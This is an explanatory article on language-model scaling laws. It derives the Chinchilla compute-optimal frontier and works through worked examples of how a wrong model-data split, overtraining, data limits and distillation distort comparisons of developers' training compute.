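# Do developers with different compute budgets sit on the same compute-to-loss curve? Overtraining, model-data allocation, data limits and distillation

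## What does a single compute-to-loss curve assume about the developers on it?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, performance means how well the model predicts text, and the resources are the model's size, the amount of training text and the amount of computation ("compute"). Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs and extrapolate it to a large one, so that a developer can estimate how well a large model will perform before paying to train it.

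Analysts also use these formulas to compare developers. If one company trains with ten times the compute of another, the formula gives the difference in prediction error. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) places two developers on one curve, one whose spending grows every year and one that never spends more than $1,000 on a run, and concludes that the gap between them eventually shrinks. Export-control policy relies on a rougher version of the idea. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes how scaling laws made the compute budget a single-number proxy for how close a model is to the frontier.

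The conversion is valid only if both developers are on the same curve. Below, the "leader" is the developer with more training compute and the "follower" is the one with less, regardless of skill.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a web corpus in which 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. Training changes the parameters in small steps to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

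The loss is the average of −ln(p) over a test text that the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95 nats per token. A model whose loss is 0.05 nats lower than another's gives the actual next token a probability about 5% higher on geometric average, and could compress the same text into 0.05 fewer nats per token.

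Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A simple count gives a good approximation to it. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much, another 4N. Over D tokens the total is

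C ≈ 6ND.

The 6ND count leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which the model relates tokens to one another, but the omitted part is usually small. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared a fuller count with 6ND for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and found ratios from 0.99 to 1.10. The paper's main model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters.

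### The three-term law and its frontier

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final losses with a formula of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, and no increase in model size or data can remove it. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters can only approximate the ideal predictor. The third is the loss added by finite training, since the model takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. A, B, α and β are positive fitted constants. The second and third terms sum to the reducible loss, L − E.

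A developer with a fixed budget C faces a trade-off, because 6ND = C means that a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) into the law and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The result is the condition

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

At the optimum, a small percentage increase in N lowers the loss by exactly as much as the matching percentage cut in D raises it. Solving for N and D gives

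N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

Put these back into the law and both penalties turn out to fall with the same power of C. The lowest loss attainable at each budget is therefore

L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β) and K = 6^γ·A·G^(−α)·(1 + α/β).

This is the compute-optimal frontier, the "single curve" in the question. Compute is its only input because the derivation already fixes how compute is split between model size and training data. Every point on the curve represents a developer who chose the optimal model size, N_opt, and the optimal amount of data, D_opt.

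### What a tenfold lead is worth

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law to 240 of the original runs, correcting an error in the published constants. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. These values give γ = 0.1783, K of about 2,708, and the frontier below.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Optimal parameters | Optimal tokens | Reducible loss (nats) | Gain from ten times the compute (nats) |
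|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.57 trillion | 0.215 | 0.072 |
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.74 trillion | 0.143 | 0.048 |
| 10^25 | 312 billion | 5.34 trillion | 0.095 | 0.032 |
| 10^26 | 1,016 billion | 16.4 trillion | 0.063 | 0.021 |

If a follower has 10^24 FLOP and a leader has 10^25, the follower's best model has about 18 tokens per parameter and a loss of 1.960 nats per token, while the leader's has about 17 and a loss of 1.912. The tenfold lead lowers loss by 0.048 nats per token. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, OpenAI's original GPT-4 roughly 2 × 10^25 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B 3.8 × 10^25. xAI's more recent Grok 4, the largest training run on Epoch AI's record, took about 5 × 10^26. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since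 2020, and at that pace a tenfold lead amounts to about 17 months of growth.

For any compute ratio r between leader and follower, the gap is

ΔL = (follower's reducible loss) × (1 − r^(−γ)).

With r = 10 the bracket is 0.34, so a tenfold lead removes about a third of the follower's reducible loss at any scale. In nats, the same ratio gives a smaller reduction as compute grows, as the last column of the table shows. The smaller reduction in nats doesn't show that the lead matters less, because loss is a measure from information theory with no fixed conversion into usefulness, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper argues that the logarithm of reducible loss tracks a model's reliability on tasks more closely, and on that scale every tenfold step in compute is the same size.

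The estimate of 0.048 nats relies on a long extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues ran their fixed-budget experiments at 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so 10^25 is more than three thousand times the top of that range, and they had only two comparable runs at large scale. The estimate also depends on the choice of fit. Gundlach and colleagues used L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7, which gives 0.061 nats for the same pair of developers. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue on theoretical grounds for an exponent of one sixth. The three exponents give similar values for the share of reducible loss that a tenfold lead removes (30% to 34%), but they differ more over long extrapolations. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute with the 2024 constants, 64 times with Liu and Gore's exponent and roughly 90 times in Fogelson and colleagues' calculation, which uses the original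 Chinchilla fit. The share is therefore more reliable than the figure in nats, which could be off by perhaps a quarter.

### Frontier-equivalent compute

Real developers miss the frontier in several ways, and comparing the misses requires a common unit. Frontier-equivalent compute is the compute that a compute-optimal run on fresh data would need to reach the loss a developer actually got. To calculate it, read the frontier backwards:

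C_eq = (K/(L − E))^(1/γ) = (2708/(L − 1.8172))^5.609.

Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP and measures a loss of 1.937 nats. The reducible loss is 0.120 nats, and the formula gives a C_eq of about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A well-planned run could have reached the same loss with about two thirds of the compute. If C_eq were above the compute actually used, the developer would be below the curve, with a lower loss than a run on the curve would reach with the same compute.

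Another advantage of measuring the gap as a ratio of compute is that it stays the same when both developers are equally inefficient. If a leader and a follower each waste half of their budget, both values of C_eq halve and the ratio between them is still ten. The gap in nats rises slightly, from 0.048 to 0.054, because both developers are then on a steeper part of the curve. Departures from the frontier therefore distort a comparison mainly when they differ between the two developers.

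However, the exponent of 5.6 makes the measure very sensitive to small differences in loss. Near 10^24 FLOP, a loss lower by 0.01 nats corresponds to 1.5 times the compute, and near 10^25 it corresponds to 1.9 times. Errors in the constants are magnified too. The standard error of E in the 2024 fit is 0.03 nats, and shifting E by that much in either direction, with the other constants fixed, moves the estimate for the developer in the example to 0.75 × 10^24 or 13 × 10^24 FLOP. This range overstates the uncertainty, because the fit estimates all five constants together and errors in one partly offset errors in another. Even so, it would be unwise to trust an estimate that combines a single published loss with constants fitted to someone else's models. The method works best within one set of experiments, where the same researchers fit the frontier and measure the departure from it.

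Frontier-equivalent compute is related to two existing measures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which one training method cuts the compute needed to match another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses "effective compute" as a possible basis for regulation. Effective compute adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in algorithms, which requires choosing a reference metric such as test loss. Both measures are mostly used to credit developers for better methods. Frontier-equivalent compute keeps the method fixed and isolates what a developer gains or loses through its model-data allocation, its data and the teacher models it distills from.

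### The conditions for reading a compute ratio as a loss gap

Whoever converts a compute ratio into nats with the formula for ΔL takes all of the following for granted:

1. Both developers use the same training recipe, meaning the same architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and quality of data.
2. Both losses come from the same test text and are in the same unit.
3. Each developer divides its compute between N and D in the way that minimises loss.
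4. Each has enough fresh text to train without repetition.
5. Neither learns from the outputs of another model.
6. Both want the lowest loss for their training compute, and nothing else.

The constants in the scaling law depend on the training recipe. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fits the three-term law separately to three architectures, using models of seven sizes at 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, and gets a separate frontier for each. Comparing developers requires knowing whether a better recipe multiplies a developer's effective compute by a constant or changes the exponent. Liu and Gore expect a constant multiplier, because they think generic features of current models fix the exponents and differences in data and architecture change only the coefficients.

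Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this on small models of up to 29 million parameters. Undoing several improvements made since 2017 to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, left the curve's exponent almost unchanged. But transformers' advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute, from 7.9 times the compute efficiency at a weak loss target to 29 times at a more demanding one. Two present-day developers who both train transformers therefore probably differ in efficiency by a roughly constant factor, though models this small are limited evidence for what happens at 10^25 FLOP. If the follower's recipe is twice as efficient as the leader's, the tenfold compute lead is effectively fivefold, and the loss gap falls from 0.048 to 0.031 nats.

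Differences in tokeniser and test text can also distort the comparison. Kaplan and colleagues note that the scale constants in their laws depend on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. They also found that testing a model on a different kind of text from its training data shifts the loss by a roughly constant amount. A shift of a few hundredths of a nat is enough to hide the example's gap of 0.048 nats. Testing both models on the same text and reporting bits per byte addresses both problems. Bits per byte is the loss in nats per token divided by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes in a token. At 4.2 bytes per token, as in Kaplan and colleagues' corpus, the gap in the example is about 0.017 bits per byte.

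When one of the remaining conditions fails, the developer moves off the frontier in a predictable direction. The frontier is the lowest loss for a given recipe and budget, so a split between N and D that doesn't minimize loss leaves a developer above it, whether the split is a mistake or a choice. Repeating text also leaves a developer above it, because a model usually learns less from a repeated token than from a fresh one, and never more. Distillation, in which a model trains on the output probabilities or generated text of a stronger "teacher", can put a developer below the frontier, because C counts only the developer's own FLOP and not the FLOP someone else used to train the teacher.

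Developers often break the condition about goals on purpose. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) stress that about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. A company that expects to serve many users also pays to run the model, and that cost rises with N. The company therefore has good reason to overtrain, which means training a model smaller than N_opt on more tokens. The model's loss is then above the frontier for its training compute.

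A shortage of text tends to affect the leader first. All the training runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis used less than one pass over their data, so the law describes training without repeated text. In the example, the follower needs 1.7 trillion tokens to stay on the curve and the leader needs 5.3 trillion. If both can draw on the same 3 trillion tokens of good text, the follower stays on the curve, while the leader has to repeat data or train a larger model on fewer tokens than is optimal. The true gap is then smaller than 0.048 nats.

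## How much does a wrong split between model size and data cost?

Between 2020 and 2022, most developers of large language models followed the best published advice of the time and trained models that were too large on too little text. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that the optimal model size grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the number of tokens only in proportion to C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues summarise the advice as saying that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) differ threefold in size, yet all three trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

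### From larger models to equal growth

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who also worked at DeepMind, used their 400 training runs to estimate the optimal split in three ways:

- They fixed the model size and varied the length of training. Models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters each trained for four different durations, and the researchers noted which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
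- They fixed the compute and varied the model size. At each of nine budgets, the losses formed a valley when plotted against model size, and a parabola through the points located its bottom. The best size grew as C^0.49.
- They fitted the three-term loss law to all the final losses at once and derived the optimum from its constants, which gave C^0.46.

All three results are close to equal growth, in which ten times the compute is split between a model about 3.2 times larger and about 3.2 times as many tokens. The researchers also tested both rules at 10^21 FLOP, where the optimal model size is 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 rule and 2.86 billion under the new one. They trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and depth-to-width ratio, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

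### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind argued that the learning-rate schedule contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion that models should grow faster than data. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually, and a model reaches its best loss only after the rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and took the losses of shorter runs from partway through it. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than a run planned for that length would have reached. This made training on less data look less effective than it is.

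The schedule error was real, but it explains little of the disagreement. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then corrected its set-up step by step. On RefinedWeb, a large web corpus, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
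|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.835 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.706 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimiser tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The original warm-up was also the same length for all models, so the small ones had to train past their optimum to finish it. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, which suggests that the decay schedule was not the main problem. The final set-up used a constant learning rate and still reproduced the result that model size and data should grow equally.

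Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by calculation. They assumed the 2022 law was true, left out the embedding parameters (the tables that turn tokens into vectors) as the 2020 study had done, and simulated training runs over that study's range of sizes. The simulated exponent was 0.74 to 0.78. So leaving out embedding parameters when studying small models is enough to turn an exponent near 0.5 into one near 0.73. The two studies differ on how much each cause contributed to the discrepancy, but both support growing model size and data in equal proportion.

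### The penalty function

The loss law also gives the cost of a wrong split. Suppose a developer keeps the budget fixed and trains a model k times smaller than the optimum, so that N = N_opt/k and D = k·D_opt. The size term A/N^α grows by a factor of k^α, and the data term B/D^β shrinks by a factor of k^β. At the optimum α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β, which means that the size term makes up β/(α+β) of the reducible loss and the data term α/(α+β). The reducible loss therefore grows by the factor

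f(k) = [β·k^α + α·k^(−β)]/(α+β).

k is below 1 when the model is too large. f does not depend on the budget, because the two shares are the same everywhere on the frontier. Using a model half the optimal size therefore raises the reducible loss by the same percentage at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25.

Since reducible loss falls as C^(−γ) along the frontier, the share of the compute that still counts is

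C_eq/C = f(k)^(−(α+β)/(αβ)).

The slope of f is zero at k = 1. Close to that point f(k) is about 1 + (αβ/2)·(ln k)², and the share of compute that counts is about exp(−(α+β)·(ln k)²/2). Because the logarithm enters as a square, small errors cost almost nothing and large ones become expensive quickly. With the 2024 constants:

| Error in model size | f(k), model too large | f(k), model too small | Compute still counting |
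|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.011 | 1.010 | 94% |
| 2 times | 1.031 | 1.031 | 84% |
| 4 times | 1.126 | 1.124 | 51–52% |
| 10 times | 1.362 | 1.352 | 18% |

With compute fixed, doubling the model size halves the number of training tokens, so a twofold error in model size changes tokens per parameter fourfold. This adds only 3% to the reducible loss, or about 0.004 nats at 10^24 FLOP, but the best split would reach the same loss with 16% less compute.

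When a leader and a follower misjudge model size by the same factor, the ratio of their effective compute doesn't change. But the error in the 2020 advice grows with the budget, because it is in the exponent. The fitted rule, N = 1.3 billion × (C/(8.64 × 10^19))^0.73, gives a model 13 times too large at 10^24 FLOP and 21 times too large at 10^25. If a follower at the smaller budget and a leader at the larger one both used it, their effective compute would be 13% and 6% of their actual compute, and the tenfold lead would shrink to about 4.6-fold. Gundlach and colleagues similarly express the gain from switching to the 2022 rule as a compute multiplier that depends on C.

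The rule probably performs worse than these two percentages suggest. It implies about 0.1 tokens per parameter at 10^24 FLOP, and the loss law fits badly at such low ratios. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five of the original runs from their fit because the losses were far higher than the law can explain. All five runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

Real developers did not follow the rule that far. The penalty function gives these estimates for four models of the period:

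| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute, 6ND (FLOP) | Size compared with optimum | Compute still counting | Frontier-equivalent compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.3 times too large | 61% | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 4.2 times too large | 50% | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 6.0 times too large | 34% | 2.9 × 10^23 |
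| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | within 5% | almost 100% | 5.9 × 10^23 |

Megatron-Turing NLG used 2.7 times the compute of GPT-3 but had only 1.5 times its frontier-equivalent compute. If both models were on a single compute-to-loss curve, their losses would differ by 0.029 nats, about twice the 0.014 nats that the scaling law predicts from their actual sizes and token counts.

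Hoffmann and colleagues tested this at full scale with Chinchilla. They estimated that the optimal size for Gopher's compute budget was 40 to 70 billion parameters, and they trained Chinchilla at the upper end of that range. According to the scaling law, Gopher's reducible loss is 0.182 nats, with 0.132 from the data term and 0.050 from the size term. Chinchilla's is 0.157 nats, split almost evenly between the two. The predicted gap is 0.026 nats, and a model with the optimal split would match Gopher's predicted loss with about half the compute.

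Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every measured result. Its loss was lower on every part of the Pile, a collection of texts from many sources. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. On BIG-bench, another broad set of tasks, it scored 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75. That is a loss difference of 0.079 nats, or somewhat under 0.06 nats per token if the perplexity is per word. Both figures are at least twice the predicted gap.

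Some of the excess probably has causes other than the split. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, a higher-precision copy of its parameters during training and a slightly different tokeniser. It went through Wikipedia 3.4 times during training, while Gopher's data mix implies about one and a half passes, so WikiText-103 may overstate Chinchilla's advantage. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that test text may have leaked into the larger training set, and they give more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench. The trial is strong evidence that Gopher was too large, but the figure of one half comes from the fitted law, since nobody trained a smaller, well-proportioned model to see where it would match Gopher.

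### How precisely researchers know the optimum

The constants in the original Chinchilla paper would have given different answers. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that they imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget, while the paper's other two methods give 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. They reconstructed the data from the position and colour of each point in one of the paper's figures, then refitted the law. The DeepMind team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting software stop before it found the best constants. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two methods.

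The early stop also made the confidence intervals far too narrow. The paper's 80% interval for the exponent of model size ran from 0.454 to 0.455. An interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. The refit gives an exponent of 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, and its interval is about 50 times wider.

Because f is so flat, these errors waste less compute than one might expect. A developer who trained at 70 tokens per parameter when 20 was optimal would have a model 1.9 times too small and would waste 13% of the compute. If a fit is correct at 10^21 FLOP but its exponent is off by 0.025, its estimate of the optimal model size at 10^25 FLOP is off by about 26%, which wastes only 2% of the compute. Liu and Gore, who set the exponents from theory and refit the same runs, get an optimum of about 36 tokens per parameter. Training at 20 when 36 is optimal, or the reverse,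 would waste about 3% of the compute.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another flaw in the original data. The parameter counts that the Chinchilla paper lists for its 50 model designs differ from those given by a standard formula, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. The researchers refitted the law with three versions of the counts, and the optimum stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter each time.

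They then distorted the parameter counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the optimal ratio but keeps it constant across budgets, and random noise mainly widens the uncertainty. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model, or introducing an error that grows or shrinks with model size, is more harmful because it makes the optimal ratio rise or fall with compute. This fits the explanation of the 2020 result, since leaving out the embeddings distorts the counts of small models most. The study shows that the 20-to-1 rule is robust to errors in one input, but all its fits reuse the same DeepMind runs, so it doesn't test whether the rule holds for other data or model designs.

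In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the parabola method, which Meta used to plan Llama 3. The real loss curve is usually lopsided, and researchers rarely centre their trial runs exactly on its minimum, so the parabola's minimum is in the wrong place. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the parabolas overestimate the optimal number of tokens by about 60% compared with a direct fit of the loss law to the same runs. Czech, Xu and colleagues estimate the wasted compute, defined as compute used minus frontier-equivalent compute, at 6.5% of the budget, or $1.4 million. The penalty function with the 2024 constants gives a similar 7 to 8%. A careful modern developer therefore wastes far less compute through a misjudged split than Gopher's developers did.

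### Different data and architectures have different optima

The optimal split between model size and data depends on the training recipe, because the constants in the loss law do. Under the law, the optimal number of tokens per parameter is proportional to (B/A)^(2/(α+β)), or (B/A)^2.8 with the 2024 constants. If better text lowers B by 10%, the optimal ratio falls by about a quarter. A model that learns more from each token needs fewer tokens, and the compute saved is better used on a larger model.

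Evidence that data quality also changes the exponent is mixed. In a 2024 study, the Chinese company DeepSeek found exponents for model size of 0.450 on an early version of its own dataset, 0.524 on a later version and 0.578 on the public corpus OpenWebText2. It concluded that better data favours larger models. But Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on OpenWebText2, close to their result on RefinedWeb. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of OpenWebText2, which is fairly small. The DeepMind team had found 0.50 on filtered web text and 0.53 on computer code. If exponents do range from 0.450 to 0.578, two developers with the same optimal model size at 10^21 FLOP would have optimal sizes more than three times apart at 10^25, and either would waste roughly 40% of its compute by using the other's rule.

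The best split also depends on architecture. Czech and colleagues compiled a table of published exponents, including those for the three designs in *Olmo Hybrid*. The exponent for model size is 0.458 for the standard transformer, 0.492 for the hybrid and 0.554 for a design without standard attention. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) studies looped models, which pass each token through the same block of parameters several times. Its best configuration is wider, uses more compute per token and trains on fewer tokens.

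Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks ("experts") for each token, shift the optimum the other way, toward more tokens per active parameter. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a law to more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. At 10^20 FLOP, the optimum moves from 1.7 billion parameters and 9.7 billion tokens for an ordinary "dense" model to 0.67 billion active parameters and 24.9 billion tokens for a model with 32 experts. This raises the number of tokens per active parameter from about 6 to 37. At 10^22 FLOP, it rises only from about 5 to 11. The dense optimum in this study is far below 20 tokens per parameter, so ratios from different studies are hard to compare.

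The unused experts add capacity with almost no extra compute, which lets a developer cut the active parameters and use the saved compute to train on more tokens. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) also finds that as models become sparser, meaning they use a smaller share of their parameters for each token, the optimal total size rises, the optimal number of active parameters falls and the attainable loss improves. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) confirms this with new runs at five compute budgets.

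The best split also depends on what a developer wants the model to do. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that performance improves with more parameters on tasks that rely on memorised facts. It also reports that performance on reasoning tasks peaks near 20 tokens per parameter and declines when the ratio is too low. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in reasoning ability.

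A difference in tokens per parameter between a leader and a follower is therefore weak evidence that either chose the wrong split. A leader with a dense model at 20 tokens per parameter and a follower with a mixture-of-experts model at 40 per active parameter may each be at their own optimum. An analyst who applied the dense law to both would conclude that the follower wasted about 4% of its compute, and would miss the larger effect that the follower's architecture reaches a lower loss with the same compute.

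## How much loss does overtraining cost at a given training budget?

The penalty function f(k) also covers overtraining, where the model is too small. At a fixed budget, a model k times too small has k² times the optimal number of tokens per parameter. But the constants in f come mostly from runs with fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, and the penalty might differ at several hundred or several thousand. Since 2024, several groups have trained models at such ratios to find out.

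### Parallel lines

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, rewrote the loss law with the degree of overtraining as one of its inputs. They use M = D/N for tokens per parameter. Together with C = 6ND this gives N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6). They also assume that the exponents α and β are equal, which is nearly true of the 2024 constants. Substituting N and D into the three-term law then gives

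L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η), with η = α/2, a = A·6^η and b = B·6^η.

The term with a is the loss from limited model size, which grows with M because a higher ratio means a smaller model. The term with b is the loss from limited data, which shrinks with M. Taking logarithms of the reducible loss separates M from C:

ln(L − E) = ln(a·M^η + b·M^(−η)) − η·ln C.

On a plot with logarithmic axes, all models with the same M therefore lie on a straight line of slope −η. Changing M moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Because the lines are parallel, the horizontal distance between them is constant, so a given degree of overtraining wastes the same share of compute at every budget.

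If α and β differ, lines of constant M bend slightly, because the two terms fall at different rates. Gadre and colleagues show that the lines are still exactly parallel if each one connects models whose M is the same multiple of the optimal ratio for their budget. Their slope is the frontier's exponent, γ. The penalty function f(k) describes the same case, with k² as the multiple.

### The 104-model test

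The researchers saw the parallel lines in experiments before they derived the formula. They then trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public datasets, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter and no repeated text. Their fitted constants give an independent estimate of the penalty. The last two columns below compare a model trained at 320 tokens per parameter with one trained at 20. At a fixed training budget, the first model is a quarter of the size of the second.

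| Training data | E | a | b | η | Rise in reducible loss | Compute still counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 1.51 | 141 | 190 | 0.121 | 13% | 37% |
| RedPajama | 1.84 | 212 | 367 | 0.136 | 12% | 43% |
| RefinedWeb | 1.73 | 157 | 246 | 0.127 | 12% | 41% |

For a model four times too small, f(k) with the 2024 constants gives a 12% rise in reducible loss, so an optimally sized model could reach the same loss with 52% of the compute. The two sets of experiments agree closely on the rise but differ on the share of compute, because the testbed's curves are flatter and offsetting the same rise takes more compute.

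In the main test, the researchers fitted the law to five small runs that used 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. Four of the runs trained models of different sizes at 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth trained the smallest model again at 320. The researchers then used the law to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama, or 640 tokens per parameter. The prediction was off by 0.7%, although that run took 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined. The same fit predicted the loss of a 6.9-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter to within 0.7%.

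The predicted loss is about 2.54 nats, so an error of 0.7% is about 0.018 nats, or 2.5% of the reducible loss. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, this error corresponds to roughly 20% of the compute. That matters little for planning a run but more for comparing developers. The law is accurate enough to reveal a fourfold error in model size, but not a small one.

The law is less accurate on some data. The 0.7% error is for test text from C4. On held-out text from RedPajama, the corpus the model trained on, the prediction for the same run was off by 15.4%, and the model did better than predicted. The researchers suspect this is because a longer run is more likely to include near-copies of the test text. Predictions were also poor for models trained on C4, which is filtered for English, and tested on computer code.

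Models with 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend, and Gadre and colleagues found that ratios from 10 to 80 were close to the frontier. Yet their fitted constants put the optimum at 3 to 7. They attribute the mismatch to fitting only runs at 20 or more and to tuning the training settings at 20. The formula is therefore better for estimating how much loss rises between 20 and 320 tokens per parameter at a fixed training budget than for locating the optimum.

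### Two developers, one or both overtraining

Because the lines are parallel, a comparison depends on whether the two developers overtrain to the same degree. The table applies f(k), using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, to the follower with 10^24 FLOP and the leader with 10^25. The last column shows the compute ratio an analyst would infer from the two losses by assuming both developers are on the frontier.

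| Case | Follower's reducible loss (nats) | Leader's reducible loss (nats) | Gap (nats) | Apparent compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither overtrains | 0.143 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 10 |
| Both models 4 times too small | 0.160 | 0.106 | 0.054 | 10 |
| Only the follower's model 4 times too small | 0.160 | 0.095 | 0.066 | 19 |
| Only the leader's model 4 times too small | 0.143 | 0.106 | 0.036 | 5.2 |
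| Follower trains 8 billion parameters, leader is optimal | 0.201 | 0.095 | 0.107 | 69 |
| Both train 8 billion parameters | 0.201 | 0.185 | 0.016 | 1.6 |

When both models are a quarter of the compute-optimal size, the leader's reducible loss is still about two thirds of the follower's, as the compute ratio predicts.

When only the follower overtrains, the gap in loss is larger than the compute ratio would suggest. The follower's optimal model has 96 billion parameters. If it instead trains one with 24 billion on 7 trillion tokens, it reaches a loss that an optimal model would reach with 52% of the compute, so the leader's tenfold compute lead looks 19-fold. With 8 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens, that share falls to 14%, the lead looks 69-fold, and the gap in loss is more than twice what the compute ratio would suggest. An observer might conclude that the follower has much worse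 methods, when it has only chosen a smaller model.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and underestimate a lead. If the leader overtrains and the follower doesn't, a tenfold compute lead looks like a fivefold one, and the follower seems to have narrowed the gap.

In the last row of the table, both developers overtrain, but by different factors. Suppose both want an 8-billion-parameter model, perhaps because it has to run on the same kind of device. This model is 12 times too small for the follower's budget and 39 times too small for the leader's. Most of the remaining loss comes from the model's size, and the leader's extra compute can't reduce that part. The gap shrinks to 0.016 nats, a third of what the compute ratio predicts, and even that gap requires the leader to find 208 trillion tokens of fresh text. Comparing two developers' small models therefore reveals little about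 the difference in their budgets.

The rows with 8-billion-parameter models are the least certain because the follower's model is trained on 2,600 tokens per parameter, four times the highest ratio in the 104-model testbed.

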